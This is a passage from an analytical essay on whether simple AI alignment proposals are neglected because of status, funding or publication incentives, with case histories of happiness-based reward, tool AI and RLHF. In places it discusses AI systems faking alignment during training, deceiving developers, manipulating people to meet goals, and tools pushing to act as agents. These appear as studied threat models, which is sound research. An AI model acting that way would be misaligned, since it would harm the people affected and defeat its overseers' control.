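| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Most alignment researchers probably belong in the top row, where Eriksson found no effect, which counts slightly against the status hypothesis. However, the equation impressed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as it impressed those who had read 10 to 100, so experience of reading research did not reduce the effect. Eriksson also cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

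However, the mathematics in alignment papers usually makes sense, and the more common worry is that it is unnecessary. A reader with a mathematics degree can see that Eriksson's equation is meaningless, but might still admire a correct proof that adds nothing to the proposal. Eriksson didn't test this possibility. Funders and officials without technical training may also be more easily impressed than the researchers they support.

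### Experts are harder on familiar subjects

Some of what looks like snobbery may just be expertise. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, which produced 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

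Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's faults. They found little sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests; for example, the effect did not vary significantly with seniority.

This could explain much of what newcomers experience with alignment researchers. An expert who has thought about reward signals for ten years will see problems in a proposal to reward good behaviour that an outsider would miss, and will rate it lower for those problems, however clever the author seems. The same expert should be just as hard on a complicated proposal in the same area.

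People more often quote the finding that highly novel proposals also scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting the pairs of subject keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, while scores rose with novelty among the less novel ones. The experimenters couldn't assign novelty at random, so they relied on statistical controls and a smaller sample of 689 scores. They accept that very novel proposals might really have worse prospects on average.

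Novelty is different from simplicity. "Train it on good examples" is a simple alignment idea but a very familiar one, so on this evidence evaluators would mark it down for adding too little. They would be more likely to penalize a strange new theory of agency for extreme novelty.

The choice of evaluator may also matter. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) studied 339 circus professionals who forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. According to *The cruelty incentive*, performers who created acts predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, and managers did no better than laypeople. The gap was widest for the most novel acts, which managers underrated. But creators overrated their own acts.

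If alignment is at all similar, the best judge of a simple training method might be someone who trains models for a living but didn't think of the method. Someone who mainly criticises other people's proposals might do worse. The analogy is loose, though, because a circus can find out within weeks whether an audience likes an act.

### Reviewers in machine learning

Machine-learning reviewers are a better comparison than circus managers, because they judge technical methods like those alignment researchers use. Some of them object to simplicity. *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies shortcuts that reviewers use to dismiss papers on language processing. The reviewing guidelines for the field's main conferences list "This method is too simple" as one such shortcut. According to the guidelines, reviewers should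 care whether a method solves the problem, and a simple method is better because it is less brittle and easier to use.

Nobody would write such a rule unless reviewers kept making the objection. But the rule also shows that the field's official view favors simple methods, the opposite of what the status hypothesis predicts.

Reviewer shortcuts of all kinds made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at one large conference in 2023. Purkayastha and colleagues had experts label 500 passages from another set of reviews. Dismissing work as "too simple" was not among the three most common shortcuts, which were, in order, demanding extra experiments without a good reason, complaining about novelty, and complaining about language errors.

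That ranking may understate the problem, because a reviewer who finds a method too simple can write that it isn't novel enough, which sounds more respectable. Even trained annotators often disagreed about which shortcut a passage contained. The study also doesn't compare simple papers with complicated ones, so it can't show whether simple methods get lower scores overall.

The evidence on complicated language is better. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) analysed 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and measured how many long, non-technical words each abstract contained. In 2018–2020, a paper whose abstract ranked at the 90th percentile for such words scored 0.075 standard deviations higher than one at the median, after allowing for factors such as abstract length. By 2023–2025, the advantage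 had fallen to 0.002 standard deviations.

The papers also changed over those years, so Zheng compared the human scores with 81,850 reviews that a single family of AI models had produced in early 2025, using the same prompt for papers from every year. The link between long words and higher AI scores was almost as strong in late papers as in early ones, which suggests that the human reviewers had changed their standards. Zheng attributes the change to chatbots, which made elaborate prose so easy to produce that reviewers stopped treating it as a sign of quality, although a change in taste would look the same in the data.

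Zheng's result concerns long words rather than difficult methods, and even the early advantage of long words was tiny. Still, it gives reason not to assume that what impressed readers in 1983 or 2012 still does. On LessWrong, elaborate prose from a newcomer now makes moderators suspicious. Someone who asks an AI model to screen alignment proposals might reintroduce the old preference for such prose without noticing.

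### Simple successes and simple failures

People love simple ideas that work, which is an obvious objection to the status hypothesis. ReLU is famous partly because it is simple, and Leong describes several simple alignment methods as breakthroughs. Citation counts can't settle the matter, because a simple method collects citations if it works but none if nobody tries it.

The hypothesis could still be true despite this objection if people respect failed complicated projects more than failed simple ones. Suppose a simple project and a complicated one each have a 5% chance of working, and success earns 100 units of respect in either case. A failed complicated project still earns 10 units because it shows the author's skill, while a failed simple one earns nothing. The expected reward is then 5 units for the simple project and 14.5 for the complicated one. Ambitious researchers would prefer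 the complicated project, even though people admire simple successes just as much.

But this comparison leaves out time. If the simple project takes a month and the complicated one a year, twelve simple projects would bring an expected 60 units in the same year. A researcher who wanted admiration and had twelve decent simple ideas would do better to try them all. Status should therefore most discourage work on ideas that are simple to state but slow or expensive to test, such as training a large model from scratch on carefully chosen examples. It is a much weaker explanation for why nobody has tried an idea that would take only a weekend to test.

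### An experiment that would settle more of this

None of these experimenters tested alignment researchers, but somebody could do so fairly cheaply. They would write a plain and a technical version of each of twelve little-known alignment proposals. Each researcher would then read six different proposals, three in the plain version and three in the technical one, with the authors' names removed.

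Writing the two versions fairly is hard. Technical writing is often more precise, and readers should prefer a precise proposal because they can test it. The plain version would therefore have to specify the same training data, procedure and measure of success in ordinary English. The technical version could add notation and a correct but unnecessary proof. A separate group of researchers would check that both versions describe the same method.

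Readers would then estimate the chance that the idea works, rate the author's ability, and say whether they would ignore the proposal, write an objection or run a test. Giving them real computing time to divide among the proposals would be even better, since readers give up nothing by rating a proposal generously. If the technical versions raised only the ratings of the author's ability, status might still affect what people choose to work on, but it wouldn't explain why readers neglect simple ideas.

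A study like this needs many readers because judgements of research are noisy. At NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, the organisers once sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers, and estimates that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the review process were run again. Different verdicts from two committees on a plain and a technical version of one paper would therefore prove very little.

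Eriksson's figures, an effect of 4.7 points and a standard deviation of 21, allow a rough estimate of the sample size needed. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level needs about 7.84 × (21/4.7)², or 157 readers who each compare one pair. (The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.) AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. If each of them read three proposals of each kind, and the comparisons were roughly independent, the experiment could detect an effect of about 3 points.

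The hypothesis is about authors as well as readers, so the researchers who served as evaluators could also choose between a simple project and a complicated one that an independent panel had judged equally promising. Half would know that colleagues would see their choice, and the other half would choose in private. If people avoid simple work because of status, the private group should pick the simple project more often.

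## Grants, prizes and publication: what the records show

A commenter on Baumann's essay *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a lot invested in the idea that AI safety is a hard problem with a difficult solution, and that its employees' salaries depended, in a sense, on their not understanding how a simple solution might work. If so, some of the people who are paid to think about simple proposals are badly placed to judge them, even if they don't care about status.

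### The salary charge

Another commenter replied that the institute was looking for simple solutions, in the sense that general relativity is simple. The commenter said it had invested in the idea that even asking the right questions is hard, and conceded that this might bias it against easy solutions.

Another argument in the exchange was that a programmer who chooses bad abstractions may get halfway through a program, decide that the problem is very difficult, and become attached to the abstractions that made it difficult. Researchers could do the same even if their salaries were guaranteed for life.

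Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at the institute, answered a similar accusation in 2023. A critic had said that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to argue the other side. Bensinger replied that pessimism had not made his institute richer. It was founded to speed up the arrival of AGI, and its first big donor, Peter Thiel, supported it because he thought its staff were techno-optimists. Thiel stopped within a few years because he decided they were too dour. Bensinger also doubted that the institute had raised more money by becoming more pessimistic after 2020.

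He was defending his employer, but this history counts against the idea that the institute became gloomy for the money. It is a weaker answer to the original charge, which was about how hard the problem is rather than how likely disaster is. Donors have little reason to fund work on a problem that is nearly solved or hopeless, so a research group has the best chance of funding if its problem looks hard but solvable. Bensinger described a similar incentive in effective altruism, where the biggest funders had become very worried about AI. He thought people there now had financial and social reasons to give "medium-sized" probabilities of disaster.

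The charge also implies that researchers would rather keep their jobs than solve a problem that many of them think could kill everyone. Few would make that choice knowingly, but they might make it without realizing, by always finding another reason why a simple method isn't good enough. Grant records can show who controls the money and what kinds of work those funders ask for, but not whether researchers are deceiving themselves in this way.

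### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, provides most of the philanthropic money. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it gave about $400 million in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders listed. Most of its own funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The table shows the larger funders and one small one, with average grants calculated from the Bulletin's figures.

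| Funder | Given in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Unknown | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $370,000 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $26,000 | $6 million |
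| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | None | $250 million |

Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding, including policy work, would fall from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, mostly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. These figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 figures are especially rough. Longview's, for example, is double what it reported for the first half of the year.

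Even past totals are uncertain. In an article published after the foundation changed its name, Transformer counted just over $205 million in foundation funding since January 2024 for groups working on transformative AI. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient. The two counts may cover different programmes, or Coefficient may have listed some grants late.

Technical alignment used to receive a small part of this funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million in 2024. In 2026 Coefficient promised more than thirteen times as much to a single organisation, Resolution, founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the non-profit Timaeus.

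Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation and will be Resolution's only funder at first. Resolution will work on theory and "rigorous" experiments, but not large training runs. It hopes either to make faster progress towards alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

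This grant fits the complaint that money goes to difficult work. Resolution's founders wrote in their launch announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But they also had a practical reason for choosing theory, because AI companies already run large experimental programmes, which the founders think are unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligence before anyone trains it. A non-profit may add more by doing work that the companies don't.

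Having one dominant funder may be less of a problem for simple proposals if they cost little to test. Fine-tuning a small model may cost only a few thousand dollars, and several funders make grants of that size. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), 13 people, each with their own grant budget, gave away $2 million through its programme in 2025. In 2023 one of them paid $7,200 for five weeks of a researcher's time.

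Suppose every funder has a 60% chance of turning down a good proposal. If five can afford it and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 8%. If only one can afford it, because the idea requires training a large model from scratch, the chance that it goes unfunded is 60%.

Funders' decisions are not fully independent, and several funders often support the same organisation. For example, FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters. Small grants can also lead to large ones. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, and its successor received $160 million three years later.

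### What applicants could ask for

Calls for proposals are more informative than grant totals because funders have to state what they want. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could request anything from credits for using existing models to the cost of starting an organisation. The foundation encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the subject to apply.

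The foundation listed 21 research areas and starred the eight it was especially keen to fund. Most of the starred areas involve finding, provoking or measuring bad behaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training. The clearest exception is "alternatives to adversarial training". Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it not to, and the foundation wanted better ways to improve a model's worst behaviour.

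A simple training method could qualify for funding under Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. The detailed guide, *TAIS RFP*, lists three promising lines of work, one of which trains a model to reason about its written rules before it answers. That is close to telling the AI to be good and making it think about what that means. The foundation also welcomed "useful kludges" and preferred thorough experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could answer the question. This suggests that it was not rewarding difficulty for its own sake.

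The foundation set stricter requirements for unconventional plans to align superintelligence, which it called "new moonshots" and listed as one of only three areas it discouraged. Applicants needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and had to explain how their plan would deal with an AI that deceives its developers. The foundation admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. It also said that its whole list of areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew.

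A newcomer could apply to test a simple method on today's models, but would struggle to get funding to argue that the same method would align a superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was pessimistic about simple solutions before it read any applications. It doubted that the remaining obstacles to aligning a superintelligence were "a straightforward engineering challenge" and thought they would probably require a more principled theory.

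The other large call came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Alignment Project began in July 2025. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute invited proposals on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Projects didn't have to address a problem on the institute's list, so almost any simple proposal was eligible on subject matter.

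UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to represent an academic institution, a non-profit or a company, and asked for their five most relevant research outputs. Reviewers assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and the team. For innovation, a proposal had to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". A careful test of an old idea could do well on the other four criteria and still lose marks on innovation, as the funding explanation predicts.

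UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. The planned timetable allowed one week for the first round of assessment. Spending half an hour on each application would have taken ten people about a full working week. Shortlisted applicants got much more attention, including about four weeks with an expert who helped them improve their plans.

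AISI described three of the winners in detail. One is an economic study of incentives and information, and another is a new mathematical method for making the results of training more predictable. The third, Scientist AI, is a system from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

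Scientist AI resembles the simple proposal to build a tool that only answers questions. It won support after a famous researcher's organisation had turned the basic idea into a detailed design. Reviewers may have accepted the idea because it was now specific enough to test, or because they trusted the researcher. Seeing how they responded to the same application from an unknown author would help to separate the two explanations.

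Other winners announced their own grants. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes a project by two economists on misalignment and trust between people and AI. The ELLIS Institute (2026) received money for five researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. None of these five projects simply tests a one-sentence idea, but AISI chose its three to show the range of the programme, so they are a poor guide to the other 55. AISI also funded up to £1 million of work per project, far more than most simple tests need.

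UK AISI says on the website for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Paying people to disagree

Two contests are the best evidence against the salary charge, at least as it applies to funders. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI at 15%, assuming that someone built AGI by 2070. An argument that moved this figure below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

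An optimist could therefore earn as much as a pessimist, and the fund might have learned that one of its main causes was much less urgent than it thought. It never paid these prizes because FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version of the Future Fund's contest in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, with six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Entrants wrote about the chance of AGI by 2043, or about the kind of catastrophe the Future Fund had asked about. A panel of staff judged each essay by how much it informed their thinking. An essay could win by clarifying an important disagreement, even if it didn't change anyone's estimate.

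Optimists won both $50,000 first prizes. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn that Soares had warned about. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within the next 30 years.

The second prizes, of $37,500, went to David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff. Wheaton put the chance that a model would by default pretend to be aligned at under 1%, and Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from historical comparisons. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each. Cohen argued that training an AI to imitate people is probably existentially safe, which comes close to a simple alignment proposal even though the contest was about forecasts. Bates argued that common risk estimates are too high because they handle uncertainty badly.

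None of the six winners argued mainly that AI was more dangerous than the foundation believed. This makes it less likely that its staff were trying to protect their budget from optimists.

But the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries, and they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a view they rejected. The prize money was less than a thousandth of what the foundation gave to AI safety in 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide for applicants still cited the optimists Wheaton, and Belrose and Pope, alongside more worried writers on whether training would produce a scheming AI. However, the call for applications made such an AI a central concern.

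### A programme for neglected ideas

AE Studio, whose survey of alignment researchers appeared earlier, specialises in neglected ideas. The company made its money from software consulting before turning to alignment, so it did not initially depend on safety funders. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts AE Studio's programme at about 15 full-time staff, who look for overlooked ideas and build prototypes. They especially want methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model more capable as well as safer and so would give companies a commercial reason to use them.

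One result is self-other overlap, a training method that AE Studio has tested on language models. It is meant to make a model represent itself and others in similar ways. The method is fairly easy to describe, but "neglected" and "simple" are different criteria, and the company would presumably be equally willing to pursue a complicated idea that others had neglected.

AE Studio tests outside researchers' ideas through *AICRAFT*, a scheme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Researchers propose an idea and receive a report of the results. AE Studio recommends promising pilots to DARPA for another three months of work. The scheme accepts ideas that will probably fail, provided the proposer can explain how success would help with alignment.

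Someone else implements the proposal and reports the results, which is almost exactly what people with untested proposals say they want. A commenter asked whether participants would also get the data and code, since a report alone leaves out much of the value of a new training method. Without the data and code, nobody else could tell whether a failure came from the idea or from the implementation.

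### Who checks the result

A researcher who has tested a simple method still has to decide where to publish it. The choice affects who looks for mistakes.

| Form | Who checks it first | Who can check it later |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | A moderator, if the author is new | Any reader, though usually only the argument |
| Conference paper | A few anonymous reviewers | Other researchers, if the authors release code and data |
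| Unpublished laboratory method | Colleagues inside the company | Outsiders can test the finished model but not the method |

Posting on a forum is faster than publishing at a conference. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at conferences, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

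The first of those reasons should worry anyone with an unusual idea, because if the field's influential people already work together, they have little need to read a stranger's paper. Transformer's article concludes that ideas in the field don't get the scrutiny they deserve and that research is concentrated in a few clusters, but its examples are mostly of fashionable work getting too little criticism. Critics think mechanistic interpretability attracted so many people partly because Anthropic's leaders and grant-makers liked it. A simple proposal could get less attention just because it was unfashionable.

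Conference reviewers are more likely to be strangers to the author, but they rarely rerun the experiments. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for evidence that an outside group had replicated or audited the central claim, and found none. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met his standard for complete reporting.

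In this small pilot, Navaie, who was proposing new rules for the field, did all the coding himself. Because the sample was only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Even so, outside checks don't seem to be routine, and complicated methods lack them too.

Navaie proposes eight duties for researchers, including reporting results that show no effect and commissioning at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Commissioning a replication would be expensive for someone who tried a simple idea over a weekend, but reporting a null result would take little effort and could do more for simple proposals than another prize contest.

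### Failures that nobody reports

Null results are sometimes published. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists one from Google DeepMind on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A much simpler tool, the linear probe, was better at detecting harmful requests. But the failure was newsworthy because sparse autoencoders had a large following. Few people would read a paper reporting that an obscure one-sentence idea had no effect.

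If nobody writes up failed tests of simple methods, those methods can look both neglected and promising. Suppose twenty teams each test a method that does nothing, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. There is a 64% chance that at least one team gets a false positive. If only successful teams publish, readers may see one success and no failures, and the field may seem oddly uninterested in following up.

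Companies have more reasons to stay silent. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances. Some researchers didn't start certain projects because they expected a refusal. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from one company, but others have similar commercial reasons to be careful.

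However, companies also have the strongest financial reason to favor simple alignment methods, which are usually cheap to use. One example is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Shallow Review lists the method's funders as "most of the industry", which shows that a very simple method can get money. Because researchers published this method, it can't show how many others companies use without publishing them.

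An outsider can learn a little from the fact that no company has published a paper on a method. Suppose a simple method has a 10% chance of working and a 50% chance that some company has tried it. If companies publish 80% of their successes and 10% of their failures, the absence of a paper lowers the chance that the method works to about 7%, and the chance that a company has already tried it and failed is 44%. With these invented numbers, the method is still worth a small test, though the test may well repeat earlier work. A public list with one sentence about each failed method would prevent much of this repetition, but companies would have to be willing to admit what they had tried.

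## Case histories: what became of simple proposals

Outsiders can't trace an idea that a company tried and quietly dropped, but a few simple proposals have long public histories. The oldest of the five below dates from 2001, when computers were far too weak to test it seriously, and the newest from 2025. The people who proposed them range from a little-known visualisation scientist to a Nobel laureate, so the five also give a rough idea of how much a proposer's standing matters.

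### Reward the AI when people are happy

Bill Hibbard worked on data visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for a computer graphics magazine, he rejected Isaac Asimov's idea of giving robots laws to obey. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to start with simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more capable machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness would discourage it.

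Hibbard himself noticed that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people score 9, 8 and 1 for happiness, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the unhappy one dies. He suggested a mother's love as the model instead, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) answered Hibbard on a mailing list within two years, having read his book on the subject, and replied almost point by point. One objection was that a machine able to rewrite itself would judge every change by its current goals. A mechanism that alters those goals would make them less likely to be achieved, so the machine would remove it and stop learning from human happiness. Yudkowsky also asked how the design would recover if the programmers were wrong that happiness was what people wanted.

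The following year, Yudkowsky wrote that "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, would meet the goal of Hibbard's machine, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine's model of the world would link happiness with family life, freedom, friends and enough to eat. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

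By 2006 the mannequins had become microscopic smiley faces tiling a galaxy, which is the image people remember. Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised expressions better than people do and would not mistake a smiley face for a human smile.

Yudkowsky gave his full answer in *Magical Categories* in August 2008. There are 1,024 ways to sort ten pictures into smiles and non-smiles, and 16 of them still fit every label after someone has labelled six pictures. With realistic images, the number remaining is astronomically large. Which one the machine picks depends on how it generalises, and the labels don't determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile if none appeared in training.

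He added that even a perfect detector would not help. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

The first of these objections holds up less well today than the second. A current chatbot is unlikely to mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person, so Hibbard had a point about recognition, at least when nobody is searching for images that fool the detector. But a machine that recognises happiness correctly may still produce it in a way that nobody wants.

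Hibbard eventually accepted something close to the second objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with the general point and called the smiley-face argument moot. But the error he admitted looks a lot like the drug scenario Yudkowsky described nine years earlier.

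None of this involved an experiment. Natasha Jaques and colleagues at Google tried a small part of the idea in 2018, in *Learning via Social Awareness*. They recorded the expressions of a few people looking at a neural network's sketches, then tuned the network to produce sketches that it predicted would get happier reactions. New viewers rated the tuned network's sketches more highly and showed more positive expressions. But the network could only draw, so the experiment couldn't test Yudkowsky's worry.

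Hibbard's case is good evidence that people do look at some simple proposals. Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, read a book by Hibbard, an outsider, and argued with him on and off for years. The exchange was not always respectful. *Magical Categories* describes most would-be designers of safe AI as "utterly unsuited to the task". But Yudkowsky's objections were specific enough for Hibbard to dispute, and one anticipated the fault Hibbard later found in his own idea.

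### Build tools instead of agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

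Agents and tools both work out which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows it to the user along with the likely consequences. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that ranks routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking a driver who prefers another route would serve. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they can simply leave out the action. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

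Karnofsky was particularly bothered that he could find almost nothing in public that addressed the idea. The papers people sent him assumed that an advanced AI would have goals, and some of the institute's supporters had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of the LessWrong post and agreed that where Karnofsky's complaints were wrong, including the part about tools, the institute had not clearly explained why in writing. Critics of the field rarely get such a direct admission of neglect.

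Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky within months, partly to defend the institute for not having addressed tool AI earlier. He said that experts had proposed many "obvious" solutions, from merging people with machines to Hibbard's, and hardly any had proposed tool AI. The institute couldn't answer every such idea in advance, so he did not think the omission was negligent. That is a reasonable account of how busy people set priorities. It also means that a proposal could wait a long time for an answer unless its author had some influence, as Karnofsky did because he was advising donors on whether to fund the institute.

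The rest of the reply was about the idea itself. "Show the user the best plan" is more complicated than it sounds, because the tool has to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, search through the plans and explain the result. Suppose the tool chooses its answers by their predicted effects, and a patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It announces that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A tool that only displays text can therefore still cause harm.

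*Tools want to become agents*, another early reply, pointed out that the AI is one of the most useful resources its owner has. A tool asked for the most efficient plan might therefore recommend letting it act as an agent.

The most influential reply was probably Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. It argued that agents would beat tools in the market because people want results rather than advice. A person in the process also becomes more of a bottleneck as the AI improves. If an AI takes an hour over a task and a person takes five minutes to approve the result, the person accounts for about 8% of the time. If the AI becomes twelve times faster, the person accounts for half, and even an infinitely fast AI could then only double the speed.

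Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than one.

For a while, Karnofsky's forecast seemed the better one. The chatbots that became popular from late 2022 mostly answered a question and then waited for the next one. But companies soon connected them to browsers, email and programming tools. The AI Agent Index (2025) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were new or had major agentic updates in 2024–2025. On its five-level scale of autonomy, chat agents operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where users intervene little.

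*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons for the shift from tools to agents. Companies want agents because their customers do, and training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent anyway. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who would much prefer non-agents, told Fortune (2026) that the commercial pressure to automate work is "irresistible".

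Gwern was therefore right about the market, but Karnofsky may still have been right about safety, since people often buy the more dangerous product. Karnofsky had also responded to a version of the market argument in 2012. He wrote that if programmers are so keen to win a race that they will release a risky agent, they are unlikely to slow down for the institute's safety theory either. He thought the sensible response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

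Karnofsky did change his mind about the wider subject. In 2012 he assumed that AI experts must have good reasons for not worrying, and thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had since met more of these experts and concluded that no established field had properly studied the risks. By then he had co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* reports that he later joined Anthropic, which builds agents.

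LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, still pursues the tool idea. It started in 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Its donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Karnofsky had first discussed tool AI with Tallinn in 2011.

LawZero has designed an AI that makes predictions. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers, so the system has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The accompanying paper gives a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor, and the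 paper includes proposed experiments to check its assumptions. LawZero is already working on agentic extensions.

### Train it on what people approve of

By 2004, Hibbard had revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like, and people's agreement would reinforce that learning. *Magical Categories* gives the revision a few lines. Yudkowsky thought the new version would lead the AI to manufacture endless copies of something resembling a programmer who says yes.

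Thirteen years after Hibbard's revision, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind got a related idea to work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices, and the robot learned to get high scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

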